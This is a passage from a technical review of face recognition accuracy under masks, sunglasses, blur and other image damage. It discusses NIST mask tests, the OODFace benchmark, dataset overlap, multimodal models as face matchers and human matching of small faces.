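| DeepGlint 002 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 2.37 | 4.55 | 1.41 | 2.54 |
| VisionLabs 008 | 0.34 | 1.39 | 5.79 | 10.14 | 4.12 | 6.64 |
| Dahua 004 | 0.38 | 3.28 | 17.84 | 20.26 | – | 11.86 |
| Neurotechnology 008 | 1.00 | 7.94 | 34.50 | 44.60 | 18.34 | 48.93 |
| Idemia 005 | 1.11 | 20.51 | 64.69 | 69.68 | 43.87 | 74.02 |

DeepGlint and Dahua were almost equally accurate without masks, but with a medium-height blue mask Dahua missed more than seven times as many people. A buyer could not have predicted this difference from their results on uncovered faces. For the median algorithm, low, medium and high masks multiplied the false non-match rate by about 10, 25 and 36. Wide masks caused about twice as many misses as round ones, which usually cover less of the face.

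Most algorithms did worse with black masks than with light-blue ones, and Ngan and colleagues could not explain why. Software drew the masks after the pictures were taken, so camera exposure can't be the reason. A real black mask may also make the camera brighten the whole picture and wash out the skin around the eyes.

Dahua's algorithm was an exception, with more misses on blue masks than on black ones. This seems to be because it rejected more of the blue-masked faces. In a sample of 10,000 pictures for each kind of mask, it produced no embedding for 12.6% of faces in medium blue masks and 5.7% in black ones. This 6.9-point difference is enough to account for the 6-point difference in misses. Idemia's algorithm, by contrast, produced an embedding for more than 99% of the faces in medium blue masks but still missed 65% of the mated pairs, so nearly all its errors came from poor localisation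 or low similarity scores.

If a border gate wrongly rejects someone, they can usually try again with their head straighter or in better light. A second attempt is less likely to help when a mask caused the rejection.

### How developers caught up

Four months later, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020) added 65 algorithms that developers had submitted since mid-March, for a total of 152. The median false non-match rate with masks was about 25% lower for the new algorithms than for the earlier ones, and some developers had cut their rates by a factor of 10. *Evaluation of Face Recognition Accuracy for Subjects Potentially Wearing Face Masks* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020), a conference presentation, shows that one developer's rate fell from 43% before March to 5% in July.

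With the largest masks, the most accurate algorithms missed about 5% of matches in both reports. Some algorithms that were very accurate without masks still missed 10 to 40% with them. Most of the early progress came from developers of less accurate algorithms catching up.

General progress may explain part of the improvement, since NIST did not know which algorithms developers had designed with masks in mind. However, a medium mask now multiplied the median algorithm's misses by about 20, down from 25. General progress should lower error rates with and without masks alike, so this drop suggests that developers also worked on masks in particular, although the two groups of algorithms came from partly different developers.

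The second report also tested pairs with masks on both pictures. An airport could face this case if it photographed a masked traveller at check-in and again at the gate, then compared the two pictures. At an unchanged threshold, most algorithms made 10 to 100 times as many false matches as they did without masks, so a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 would rise to between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. When only the probe had a mask, false matches usually became slightly rarer.

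A shared covering makes strangers look more alike, as the black bands probably did, but two algorithms, from Idemia and Pensees, avoided this problem. Each had nearly the same false match rate for every combination of masked and unmasked pictures. Idemia's previous algorithm had missed 65% of people in medium blue masks.

Ngan and colleagues outline one way to build such a system. It stores features of both the whole face and the *periocular region* (the eyes, eyebrows and surrounding skin). If a detector finds a mask in either picture, the system compares only the periocular features. Otherwise, it compares the whole faces.

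By late 2023, masks caused far fewer errors than in 2020. Neurotechnology's *FRTE Face Masks Effects*, a vendor's summary of NIST's results as of 20 December 2023, gives the lowest false non-match rates among 263 submissions as 0.60% with masks and 0.13% without. The company's own algorithm, which ranked third with masks, had rates of 0.75% with masks and 0.21% without. Its January 2020 algorithm had a rate of 34.5% with a medium blue mask. The summary gives the false match rate as one in a million, ten times stricter than in 2020, so the comparison may understate the improvement.

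Software drew all these masks in a single colour, and the travellers cooperated and mostly looked at the camera. Both conditions make the task easier than recognising a masked stranger in a surveillance picture.

### Real masks and real sunglasses

Erakın and colleagues, who used web photographs to show that real sunglasses hinder recognition more than painted patches do, also collected pictures of people in real masks. The table gives the percentage of searches that ranked the right person first. The painted patches covered either the eyes or the nose and mouth in the same pictures of 161 people.

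| Model | Eyes painted over | Nose and mouth painted over | Real sunglasses | Real masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, 100 layers | 98.25 | 98.21 | 86.60 | 85.34 |
| ArcFace, 50 layers | 95.92 | 96.81 | 84.18 | 76.08 |
| ArcFace, 34 layers | 95.43 | 96.64 | 83.51 | 73.71 |
| MobileFaceNet | 83.13 | 86.98 | 77.16 | 70.04 |
| VGGFace2 | 75.65 | 88.56 | 76.83 | 79.31 |

Painting over the eyes lowered scores more than painting over the nose and mouth for every model except the largest, which did about equally well on both. With real coverings, four of the five models did worse on masks than on sunglasses. The two groups of photos weren't matched, because the sunglasses searches covered 161 people and the mask searches 67, with only 47 people in both. But a smaller gallery should make the mask searches easier, so their lower scores suggest that real masks were at least as hard as sunglasses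 for those four models. A mask usually hides more of the face than sunglasses do, which may outweigh the greater importance of the eyes.

VGGFace2, the exception, may have had an advantage. The researchers filtered the web photographs with a 50-layer network trained on the VGGFace2 collection, and the model they tested as VGGFace2 has the same design and training data. The filter would have removed the masked pictures that this model found hardest.

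Verification results don't depend on the size of the gallery. The largest ArcFace model had an equal error rate (the rate at which false acceptances and false rejections are equally frequent) of 8.8% with sunglasses, 8.3% with masks, and just over 1% on uncovered faces.

Results from the same collection are a reason for caution about NIST's drawn masks. When the researchers drew realistic masks on clear pictures of the 67 people, the largest model ranked the right person first in 99.00% of searches, compared with 85.34% for real masks. The looser filter for covered pictures probably explains part of this gap, as it did for sunglasses.

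### Recognising people by the eye region

If a mask hides the lower face, a model could rely on the eye region alone. Pararajasingham tested this idea on photographs from the same collection, using DINOv2, a general-purpose image network trained on 142 million unlabelled pictures. Pararajasingham adapted the network to faces with LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original network unchanged.

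One version took the whole face as input, and another took a crop with the eyes, eyebrows and top of the nose. Two more combined both views, one weighting them equally and the other using a small network to set the weights for each picture. A fifth version took the whole face but used the original DINOv2 network without LoRA, training only the layers that turn its output into an embedding.

The table gives each model's AUC, averaged over three training runs.

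| Model | Masks | Sunglasses | Uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole face, without LoRA | 0.830 | 0.878 | 0.933 |
| Whole face, with LoRA | 0.885 | 0.891 | 0.941 |
| Eye region only | 0.922 | 0.791 | 0.888 |
| Both, equal weights | 0.913 | 0.895 | 0.943 |
| Both, learned weights | 0.899 | 0.892 | 0.946 |

The eye-region model had the highest AUC on masked faces and by far the lowest on faces with sunglasses. The equal blend was best on faces with sunglasses, but only 0.004 ahead of the adapted whole-face model. Combining the eye-region and whole-face views was safer than relying on the eyes alone, but there is little evidence that it improved on the whole-face model for people in sunglasses.

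The mask test used 47 mated and 376 non-mated pairs from only nine people, while the sunglasses test used 277 mated and 6,371 non-mated pairs from 24 people. When each of the nine people was left out in turn, the eye-region model kept its lead on masks in eight of the nine cases, but it lost that lead under a stricter measure. At a false accept rate of 1%, it accepted only 8.5% of mated pairs with masks (about 4 of the 47), the lowest share of the five models. The equal blend accepted 29.1% and the learned blend 31.9%. The eye-region model ordered most pairs well but gave a few pairs of strangers very high scores, which has little effect on AUC.

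On masked faces, the small network gave the whole-face view 71 to 75% of the weight, although that view was missing most of the face. When Pararajasingham replaced the learned weights with equal ones in the same trained model, the model's AUC on masked faces rose from 0.899 to 0.925.

Thresholds were also unreliable. Pararajasingham chose them on separate validation pictures, aiming for a false accept rate of 1% on the test. With the learned blend, the actual rate over the three runs averaged 2.2% on masks, 0.9% on sunglasses and 3.2% on uncovered faces. The threshold for masks depended on only 270 non-mated validation pairs and could accept at most two of them, so a couple of unusual pairs could change it a lot.

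The same threshold gave an average false accept rate of 4.0% on MFR2, another small collection with masked faces, and 32% on RMFRD, a larger set of masked faces from the web. Nobody has independently checked the labels in RMFRD, so some of the false accepts there may be labelling errors. Even so, an operator who trusted the 1% figure would have badly underestimated the false accept rate.

None of the five models is a strong face recogniser. SFace, the ordinary face model whose AUC on sunglasses was 0.944, reached 0.940 on masks when the faces were properly aligned. A model can therefore do fairly well on masks without specialising in the eye region. The result doesn't show that SFace's design is better, because it was trained on different pictures and its faces were cropped differently.

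### Ignoring the covering or filling it in

Comparing only the eye region is a crude way to ignore the features that a covering corrupts. *A Comprehensive Study on Occlusion Invariant Face Recognition under Face Mask Occlusions* (Hemathilaka and Aponso, 2022) describes a finer method, the pairwise differential Siamese network. The network learns which features a covering at a given place on the face corrupts, then discards them before the comparison. Goswami and colleagues similarly switched off the filters that a distortion changed most.

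An invented example with four-number embeddings shows the benefit and the drawback. A woman's gallery picture has the embedding (3, 2, 1, 2), and a stranger's has (3, 1, −2, −2). A mask leaves the first two numbers of the woman's probe embedding intact but corrupts the other two, giving (3, 2, −2, −1).

| Numbers compared | Score with her own picture | Score with the stranger |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.50 | 0.94 |
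| First two only | 1.00 | 0.96 |

The search ranks the stranger first when it uses all four numbers. Discarding the two spoiled numbers corrects the ranking, but the right woman leads by only 0.04 because the remaining two hold less information about who she is. The stranger's score is also slightly higher than before, so a threshold chosen for complete embeddings may not suit reduced ones.

An image generator can fill in the hidden part of a face without any change to the recognition model, but the generated part is a guess. Borges, de Campos and de Queiroz (2021), in *Towards robustness under occlusion for face recognition*, tested this on 614 photographs of 307 celebrities. The task was only to identify which of these 307 people each photograph showed. They covered the photographs with eight plain grey shapes and made a filled-in version of each, which gave 16 test sets. The shapes included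 a surgical mask, a watermark-like pattern, and one that hid both eyes and most of the hair.

A 101-layer network misidentified the person in 17.9% of the uncovered pictures. Its error rate at least doubled with every covering except one that hid only the background. Filling in the hidden parts reduced its errors, especially with small coverings and with the watermark, where the error rate fell nearly to the level for uncovered pictures. A watermark leaves visible skin close to every hidden point, so the hidden parts are easier for the generator to fill in.

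The researchers also trained a second network with CutMix, a method that pastes a rectangle from one training photograph into another and changes the label in proportion. If a quarter of a picture of Anna shows Maria, the label becomes 75% Anna and 25% Maria. The network can't rely on one small part of the face, because that part may belong to somebody else. The second network's error rate on uncovered pictures was 17.4%, about the same as the first network's, and it made fewer errors than the first with every covering.

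For this second network, filling in the face increased the errors with three coverings that each hide at least one eye: one eye, one side of the face, and both eyes with most of the hair. A network that already works well with a grey patch has less to gain from a repair, and it may treat generated eyes as the person's own. In Cho and colleagues' test, portraits with generated eyes almost always matched their originals, but both pictures came from the same photograph. Here the network had to recognise the person from other photographs, and the generated eyes could lead it to match the wrong person.

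### Does robustness to masks carry over to covered eyes?

Whether better mask handling hurts recognition of people in sunglasses depends on how a developer achieves it. A model that handles masks by relying more on the eyes should do worse when sunglasses hide them, as Pararajasingham's eye-region model did. A system like the one Ngan and colleagues outline would switch to the eye region only after detecting a mask. If someone wore only sunglasses, it would still compare whole faces, so the mask handling would have no effect. If someone wore both, it would switch to the region that the sunglasses hide.

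Training on varied coverings is more promising. The CutMix network was trained on faces partly covered by rectangles from other faces, not by the grey shapes used in the test. It still made fewer errors than the ordinary network with every grey shape, including the one over both eyes. This is evidence that training with random patches can make a network more reliable when the eyes are covered, but Borges and colleagues did not train a network on masks alone and then test it on covered eyes.

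NIST's figures also don't show whether Neurotechnology's developers trained their model to handle any missing part of the face or only to rely on the eyes. Either could explain the fall in its false non-match rate from 34.5% to 0.75%.

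## OODFace: 30 kinds of image change tested on 22 systems

A model that handles masks well may still fail on blur, and tests that use different models and photographs can't show which kind of damage does more harm. *OODFace* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, December 2024, revised March 2025) tested 19 open models and three commercial services on the same photographs, altered by 30 kinds of change. The name refers to out-of-distribution images, which are unlike those a model trained on. AdaFace, the best open model overall, judged 99.80% of pairs correctly when the pictures were pixelated and 98.43% when random blocks covered part of the face, but only 87.34% when the pictures were out of focus.

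### The changes and the formulas

Twenty of the changes are corruptions involving lighting and weather (such as fog and low contrast), the camera sensor (defocus blur, colour shift and pixelation), movement, data processing (five kinds of noise, and JPEG compression) and obstruction (random blocks, frost and splashes on the lens). The other ten alter the person's appearance. Image-editing software made people look older or younger, opened or closed their mouths and eyes, turned their heads, and added either makeup or both glasses and a fringe. Each change has five levels of severity, which gives 150 altered versions of a picture.

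The main test used the 6,000 face pairs in LFW. OODFace aligned the faces before damaging them, so the open models never had to find a face in a damaged image. It repeated the test on CFP-FP, which pairs frontal with profile views, and on frames from YouTube videos.

The average accuracy under corruption is

Acc_cor = (1/20) Σ_c (1/5) Σ_s Acc_c,s

where Acc_c,s is the accuracy for corruption c at severity s. The relative corruption error is the share of the clean accuracy that the model loses:

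RCE = (Acc_clean − Acc_cor) / Acc_clean

AdaFace's relative error is (99.83 − 95.20) / 99.83, or 4.6%. A system that fails completely and can only guess still gets half of the pairs right, so its relative error is about 50%, not 100%. The average gives every corruption the same weight, so the five kinds of noise together count five times as much as defocus blur. An operator whose cameras produce blurred faces learns more from the blur results alone than from the average.

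### Blur, pixelation and random blocks

The table gives accuracy on LFW at each severity for AdaFace and FaceNet, a 2015 design. The pixel widths are correct only if the aligned faces were 112 pixels wide, the usual size.

| Severity | Pixelated to | AdaFace | FaceNet | Blur radius | AdaFace | FaceNet | Area covered | AdaFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 pixels | 99.83 | 99.18 | 3 | 99.82 | 99.02 | 5% | 99.80 | 98.05 |
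| 2 | 56 pixels | 99.83 | 99.18 | 4 | 99.70 | 98.65 | 10% | 99.62 | 96.63 |
| 3 | 45 pixels | 99.82 | 99.05 | 6 | 97.38 | 96.73 | 15% | 99.10 | 94.43 |
| 4 | 34 pixels | 99.78 | 98.68 | 8 | 86.78 | 92.47 | 20% | 98.53 | 91.32 |
| 5 | 28 pixels | 99.77 | 98.07 | 10 | 74.87 | 84.62 | 25% | 97.07 | 88.25 |

AdaFace's five blur scores average 91.7%, but the paper's summary table lists 87.34%. By either figure, AdaFace scores far lower on blur than on pixelation. For FaceNet and ArcFace, the averages match the table.

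In OODFace's own table, accuracy averaged over the 19 models was 86.9% with defocus blur and 93.2% with random blocks, so an out-of-focus picture did more harm than a partly covered one. This contradicts the paper's text, which describes the loss from sensor faults as negligible for most models and names defocus blur as an example. Colour shift and pixelation, also sensor faults, hardly lower accuracy, which may be why the blur's effect went unnoticed.

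Pixelation and blur both remove fine detail, and they differ mostly in how much they remove. At the highest severity, pixelation replaces each square of 4 by 4 pixels with one colour. The strongest blur spreads each point over a disc about 20 pixels across, more than half the distance between the eyes in a crop of the usual size. Severity 5 of one corruption is therefore not comparable with severity 5 of another. In the tests by Knoche and colleagues, most of the drop in performance came between 28 and 14 pixels, so OODFace's pixelation test stops just before the range where small face size seriously impairs recognition.

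Measuring accuracy on LFW also makes pixelation look mild. LFW has equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs, and most of the non-matching pairs are easy to tell apart, so a good model can lose much of its margin and still classify nearly every pair correctly. Under the same bell-curve assumption as for DeepID2+, FaceNet's 99.23% on clean pictures corresponds to a true accept rate of about 54% at a false accept rate of one in a million, and its 98.07% at the strongest pixelation corresponds to about 27%. Real scores don't follow bell curves that far from the average, but the example shows how losing about one point of accuracy can mean half as many correct matches at a strict threshold.

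The random blocks are ellipses, placed anywhere in the picture until they cover between 5% and 25% of it. They will seldom hide both eyes, so AdaFace's score of 98.43% is little evidence of how it would handle dark glasses. The set with drawn glasses and a fringe is a closer test, since its hardest version combines reflective lenses with hair over the forehead. AdaFace averaged 99.31% over the five versions and FaceNet 94.80%. But Erakın and colleagues found that real sunglasses can be much harder than anything drawn on the image.

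FaceNet was the most accurate of the 19 models on defocus blur but only about average on random blocks. Grm and colleagues saw the reverse in GoogLeNet, which handled missing pixels best and blur worst. Kang and colleagues suggest that training with the triplet loss may explain FaceNet's resistance to blur. FaceNet also has a different network design from the others, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

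The results for age, expression and head pose probably reflect flaws in the editing software more than the effect of these changes on face recognition. At the mildest setting, AdaFace scored between 96.79% and 96.86% on all eight of these changes, about three points below its clean accuracy. A slightly older face and a slightly opened mouth are unlikely to lower accuracy by the same amount to within a tenth of a point. It is more likely that the software spoiled about the same share of pictures whatever the edit.

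### Clean accuracy as a guide

Most published comparisons rank models by accuracy on clean pictures, and 17 of the 19 models here score above 99% on LFW. The table shows how seven of them did on damaged pictures.

| Model | Clean | All corruptions | Pixelation | Defocus blur | Random blocks | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaFace | 99.83 | 95.20 | 99.80 | 87.34 | 98.43 | 87.68 |
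| TopoFR | 99.78 | 92.49 | 98.61 | 85.53 | 98.10 | 82.18 |
| ResNet50 | 99.72 | 91.23 | 99.09 | 86.73 | 93.24 | 84.10 |
| ArcFace | 99.50 | 95.16 | 98.46 | 88.31 | 94.58 | 93.21 |
| MobileFace | 99.43 | 91.50 | 98.29 | 86.16 | 91.73 | 84.66 |
| FaceNet | 99.23 | 92.51 | 98.83 | 94.30 | 93.74 | 87.84 |
| SphereFace | 98.20 | 84.63 | 94.42 | 79.71 | 86.13 | 73.13 |

TopoFR, a model from 2024, was among the three most accurate on clean pictures but did no better than the much older FaceNet on damaged ones. MobileFace, with 1.2 million parameters, slightly outperformed ResNet50, which has 40 million. Kang and colleagues conclude that robustness to corruption is uncorrelated with accuracy on clean pictures.

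A model that does badly on clean pictures will usually do badly on corrupted ones too. Across the 19 models in OODFace's table, the correlation between clean and corrupted accuracy is about 0.77, and it is still about 0.59 without the two weakest models, SphereFace and CosFace. But clean accuracy can't separate the good models from one another. The seven models that scored above 99.6% on clean pictures ranged from 91.2% to 95.2% on corrupted ones.

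AdaFace's narrow lead over ArcFace depends on the mix of corruptions, because ArcFace did better on noise and AdaFace did better on covered and pixelated pictures. Noise caused the largest losses in the benchmark, but some of the printed settings must be wrong. The paper's appendix gives the mildest salt-and-pepper noise as 0.01% of the pixels. That is about one pixel in a crop 112 pixels wide, yet it supposedly lowered SphereFace's accuracy from 98.2% to 77.0%.

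### Repairing the pictures and hardening the models

Kang and colleagues also ran the damaged pictures through three restoration programs, GFPGAN, CodeFormer and DiffBIR, before recognition. Restoration helped most with noise. GFPGAN raised accuracy on salt-and-pepper noise by an average of 21 points across the 19 models, but slightly lowered average accuracy for defocus blur, pixelation and random blocks.

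With defocus blur, the effect of face restoration depended on how good the recognition model already was. GFPGAN improved SphereFace by 10 points but worsened AdaFace by 11. ElasticFace, another strong model, lost 7 points with GFPGAN, 8 with CodeFormer and 14 with DiffBIR. Kang and colleagues think the restoration programs distort facial features that a strong model could still use. Super-resolution could also distort these features.

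Training against computed attacks made models less accurate on corrupted images. Seven models trained this way averaged between 74% and 83% accuracy, while ordinary models with the same loss functions averaged between 91% and 94%. With random blocks, the seven fell to between 65% and 73%. They were also less accurate on clean pictures, where the best reached 94.9%.

### Refusals by the commercial services

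The three commercial services, from Aliyun, iFLYTEK and Tencent, had to do their own face detection. They found every face in the clean pictures but often returned "no face detected" for damaged ones. Kang and colleagues therefore report the rejection rate, the accuracy on the accepted pairs, and the share of all pairs that the service judged correctly.

| Service | Damage | Rejected (%) | Right, of accepted (%) | Right, of all (%) |
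|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aliyun | Pixelation | 0.55 | 99.75 | 99.20 |
| iFLYTEK | Pixelation | 0.02 | 96.45 | 96.43 |
| Tencent | Pixelation | 0.08 | 99.63 | 99.55 |
| Aliyun | Defocus blur | 9.55 | 98.58 | 89.17 |
| iFLYTEK | Defocus blur | 1.20 | 88.56 | 87.49 |
| Tencent | Defocus blur | 5.60 | 96.79 | 91.37 |
| Aliyun | Random blocks | 39.91 | 97.86 | 58.81 |
| iFLYTEK | Random blocks | 29.54 | 86.87 | 61.21 |
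| Tencent | Random blocks | 40.36 | 98.77 | 58.91 |

With random blocks, Tencent's service was right on 98.77% of the pairs it accepted, which looks as good as AdaFace. But it had rejected 40.36% of them:

(1 − 0.4036) × 0.9877 = 0.589

Out of 6,000 pairs, it refused about 2,422, judged 3,534 correctly and got 44 wrong. If refusals count as failures, it failed on about two in five pairs. A buyer who saw only the 98.77% would expect about one failure in 80.

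The sum is correct only if the rejection rate counts pairs, and the service can reject a pair because of either picture. If both pictures had blocks and each failed independently, the service missed a face in about 23% of individual pictures.

The last column, by contrast, understates performance because it counts every refusal as a mistake. At a locked door, a refusal correctly keeps a stranger out, and refusing a poor picture can be a deliberate safeguard. If Tencent's service had answered "different people" for every pair it refused, and half of those pairs did show different people, it would have scored about 79%. To judge such a service, an operator needs at least the rejection rate and the accuracy on accepted pairs.

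The average accuracy on accepted pairs is also misleading. Aliyun's service rejected every pair with salt-and-pepper noise, so its accuracy there is undefined, but the paper counts it as zero, which gives Tencent the best average. Over the other 19 corruptions, Aliyun was right on 99.2% of accepted pairs and Tencent on 98.1%. But Aliyun also rejected the most pairs, 35% on average compared with Tencent's 20%, so its lead may come from leaving out the hardest pictures.

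The open models' scores aren't directly comparable with these results, because those models didn't have to find the faces. A complete product built on AdaFace would also need a detector that can find faces despite the random blocks.

### People who appear in both training and test pictures

Small differences on LFW are also hard to trust because many models were trained on photographs of people who appear in it. A 2024 study by Wu and colleagues, cited in *Contamination at the Operating Point* (Dai, Taha and colleagues, 2026), found 46.93% of LFW's people in the training set MS1MV2. Wu and colleagues estimated that such overlap raises accuracy by at most about one percentage point, but in November 2026 Dai and colleagues showed that the effect on error rates can be far larger at strict thresholds.

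The researchers tested a model trained on WebFace42M, a collection of 42 million photographs of two million people. They took the test pictures from MS1MV3, which shows 93,431 people. To find out who was in both collections, they searched for each test person in WebFace42M, using a recognition model trained on other data. Even someone who isn't among the two million people will have a fairly similar face to one of them, so the researchers measured the best match scores for 4,000 people whose own entries they had hidden. Only 0.1% of these people scored above 0.52, so the researchers used that score as the cut-off. This flagged 88.6% of the people in MS1MV3 as also being in WebFace42M.

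The researchers then removed the flagged people from the test, merged duplicate entries and left the model unchanged. The table gives the false non-match rate in percent.

| False match rate | Everyone | Flagged people removed | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.46 | 1.65 | 3.6 times |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.71 | 4.49 | 6.3 times |
| 1 in a million | 1.38 | 19.14 | 13.9 times |

In 20 separate draws that instead kept the same number of people at random, the rate at one in a million stayed between 1.24% and 1.87%, so the smaller test set does not explain the increase.

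Most of the growth in misses at stricter settings comes from the higher threshold. Photos of two different people typically score about the same whether or not the model trained on those people, but the highest scores are much lower for people it trained on, because training pushed lookalikes apart. At a false match rate of one in a million, the highest scores determine the threshold. Removing the flagged people from the test set raised the threshold from 0.34 to 0.53, which multiplied the misses by about 4.1. People the model didn't train on are also harder to match at an unchanged threshold, which multiplied the misses by another 3.4.

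MS1MV3 is an extreme case, with nearly nine in ten of its people flagged. The 19.14% figure has a 95% interval of 15.8% to 23.8%. The search also flagged 14.3% of the people in IJB-C, a common test set, although the makers of WebFace42M had reported removing IJB-C's people from their training set. A visual check of a sample suggests that about 9.9% of IJB-C's people were still in it.

The audit used no artificially damaged pictures, so it can't be used to correct OODFace's scores, but it does show that overlap can distort comparisons between models. At a false match rate of one in a million, a public model had 3.2 times as many misses as one of the researchers' models on the full test set, but only 1.5 times as many on the cleaned one. AdaFace's lead of 0.04 points over ArcFace in OODFace could easily come from a difference in training pictures.

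The audit flagged 60.0% of the people in RMFD and 49.3% in RMFVD, two widely used masked-face test sets made from web images of Chinese celebrities. It flagged between 0% and 0.3% in three masked-face sets for which researchers had photographed volunteers.

Removing the flagged people from RMFD leaves 161 with both masked and unmasked pictures, which gives 161 × 160 / 2 = 12,880 pairs of strangers. Dai and colleagues require at least ten expected false matches for a usable estimate, so RMFD is too small to measure a false match rate much below one in a thousand. PKU-Masked-Face, one of the volunteer sets, has 1,015 people left, enough to measure a rate of one in 10,000. NIST's mask tests use pictures from immigration offices and border crossings, so they should overlap much less with celebrity collections.

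### Multimodal models as face matchers

Kang and colleagues also tested multimodal models, general-purpose language models that accept pictures. They showed each model pairs of damaged face pictures and asked it to answer 1 if both showed the same person and 0 if not. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, was right in 98.98% of cases and Qwen-VL-Plus in 87.76%. Two open models answered 0 almost every time. Kang and colleagues see multimodal models as a promising way to handle damaged pictures.

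The evidence for that is weak. The paper's appendix doesn't give the number of pairs, but both percentages fit a test with 98 pairs, of which GPT-4o-mini judged 97 correctly and Qwen-VL-Plus 86. With so few pairs, GPT-4o-mini's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 94% to nearly 100%. The appendix gives no score for a face recognition model on the same pairs, so the result can't show that GPT-4o-mini handles damaged images better than AdaFace. Training on some of the same photographs may also have raised GPT-4o-mini's score, since LFW's photographs come from the web and OpenAI's training data is not public.

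A much larger test of open models had less favourable results. In *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025) asked 27 of them the same kind of question about 6,000 pairs of pictures from each of several standard collections, without added damage. The best, Qwen2-VL-7B, reached 93.28% on LFW, compared with 99.83% for a 50-layer network trained with the AdaFace method. On AgeDB, where the two pictures in a pair can be 30 years apart, the scores were 66.03% and 98.28%. Many of the models did no better than guessing. Larger models weren't always better, and the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL scored ten points lower on LFW than the 7-billion-parameter one. The researchers left out commercial models because the collections' licences didn't allow their use.

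*Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026), a more recent test, still found large errors. Google's Gemini averaged 90.0% on face verification, with 80.1% for Asian women, its weakest group. That result dates from April, and newer models may do better.

*FaceXBench* (2025) includes low-resolution recognition among its 14 tasks. But it uses multiple-choice questions, some about several pictures, and Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel warn that its accuracies aren't comparable with those of ordinary face recognition models.

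A yes-or-no answer also gives the operator no threshold to adjust. If a model wrongly accepts 3% of strangers, a border agency can't make it stricter. The agency could prompt the model for a similarity score instead and set a threshold on that, but a false accept rate of one in a million would require the model to rank even the most similar strangers reliably, which a test with 98 pairs can't measure.

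## How well people recognise small or partly covered faces

People also have trouble recognising small or partly covered faces, although the damage is often said to be slight to people and serious for models. "Slight" can mean that the picture still looks good, that people can still tell who it shows, or that they feel sure of their answer, and these don't always go together. Sunglasses leave a photograph sharp, but people match strangers' faces less accurately when the face in one picture is wearing them. People do little better than guess who a very small, poor-looking face belongs to, yet they still feel fairly sure. When Merino and colleagues gave the same small faces to people and to a model, the model did far better at every size but the smallest.

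### Matching strangers at five sizes

Merino and colleagues showed 100 untrained university students and employees the same 320 pairs of men's mugshots, half of which showed the same man twice. They kept one picture in each pair sharp and shrank the other until the eyes were 30, 20, 15, 10 or 5 pixels apart, then enlarged it smoothly to the size of the sharp one. Participants had 15 seconds to decide whether both pictures showed the same man, and could answer "no", "probably not", "unsure", "probably yes" or "yes".

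The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Certainty is an average in which a plain yes or no counts as 100%, a "probably" as 50% and "unsure" as zero. The last column gives an ArcFace model's results on the same pairs.

| Eye distance | People, all pairs | People, mated | People, non-mated | Certainty | ArcFace, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 pixels | 66.2 | 64.1 | 68.2 | 79.3 | 96.9 |
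| 20 pixels | 63.5 | 63.3 | 63.5 | 78.5 | 98.4 |
| 15 pixels | 58.3 | 54.3 | 62.5 | 78.0 | 100 |
| 10 pixels | 50.7 | 44.0 | 57.4 | 77.0 | 95.3 |
| 5 pixels | 35.9 | 29.0 | 42.7 | 70.7 | 26.6 |

When face size fell from 30 to 10 pixels, people's accuracy dropped by more than 15 points, but their certainty dropped by only about 2. They also spent less time on the smallest faces, 4.5 seconds on average compared with 5.8 at 30 pixels, although the people who took 6 to 9 seconds were the most accurate.

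The test apparently counted "unsure" as a wrong answer, which may help explain why people scored 35.9% on the 5-pixel pairs, lower than if they had guessed every time. The certainty figures limit how much this can explain. A certainty of 70.7% means that people gave a verdict, definite or probable, on at least 70.7% of these pairs. If 35.9% of all answers were right, at most 35.9 / 70.7 = 50.8% of the verdicts were right, and the share could be that high only if nobody answered "probably". At 10 pixels, the same calculation puts the share of right verdicts between 50.7% and 65.8%, so people may still have had some ability to recognise faces at that size.

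For mated pairs at 5 pixels, the upper limit is 41.6%, so most people who gave a verdict on two pictures of the same man said the pictures showed different men. One reason may be that the researchers chose hard pairs, to imitate the candidates that a search returns. They used an ArcFace model to find pictures of the same man with low similarity scores and pictures of different men with high ones.

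Pairs that are hard for a model can be hard for people too. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) showed 801 untrained people good photographs of strangers whom commercial algorithms had wrongly matched. The reviewers caught fewer of these errors at stricter thresholds, where only the closest lookalikes still match.

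Each size had its own 64 pairs, showing different men, so small differences between neighbouring rows may come from the men rather than the number of pixels. Differences between the men can hardly explain a fall from 66% to 36%.

### The model on the same pairs

At every size down to 10 pixels between the eyes, ArcFace got at most 3 of the 64 pairs wrong, using a single threshold set for one false match in 10,000. For moderately small faces, the results were therefore the opposite of the common claim. The pictures looked poor and people did badly on them, but the model's accuracy barely fell.

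At 5 pixels, the model scored 26.6% and people 35.9%, both below the 50% that answering "different" every time would have scored. Merino and colleagues conclude that people were better than the model at this size, but these scores are a weak basis for preferring human judgement.

The model's result is also odd, because it accepted only 6 of the 32 mated pairs but 21 of the 32 non-mated ones. When Pangelinan and colleagues searched with faces of about this size at a fixed threshold, their models rejected nearly everybody. A model that did the same here would have judged almost all the non-mated pairs correctly. Either something unusual happened to these 64 pairs or the published figures contain an error.

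Whether a model fails at this size also depends on its training. The model that Knoche and colleagues retrained on small faces still judged most pairs correctly, although it was probably tested on easier pairs.

### How people do on clear pictures

Merino and colleagues did not include pairs in which both pictures were sharp, so their test can't measure how much the 30-pixel resolution reduced accuracy. Untrained people often make mistakes even with clear photographs of strangers. On the Glasgow Face Matching Test, 300 people judged 89.9% of pairs correctly, but its pictures of the same person came from a single session and differed mainly in the camera used. The Kent Face Matching Test pairs a passport-style portrait with a student identity photograph taken an average of 8.8 months apart, and people score only about 66% on it, the same as for 30-pixel faces. The low starting point in the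 mugshot test may therefore come mostly from the difficulty of the pairs.

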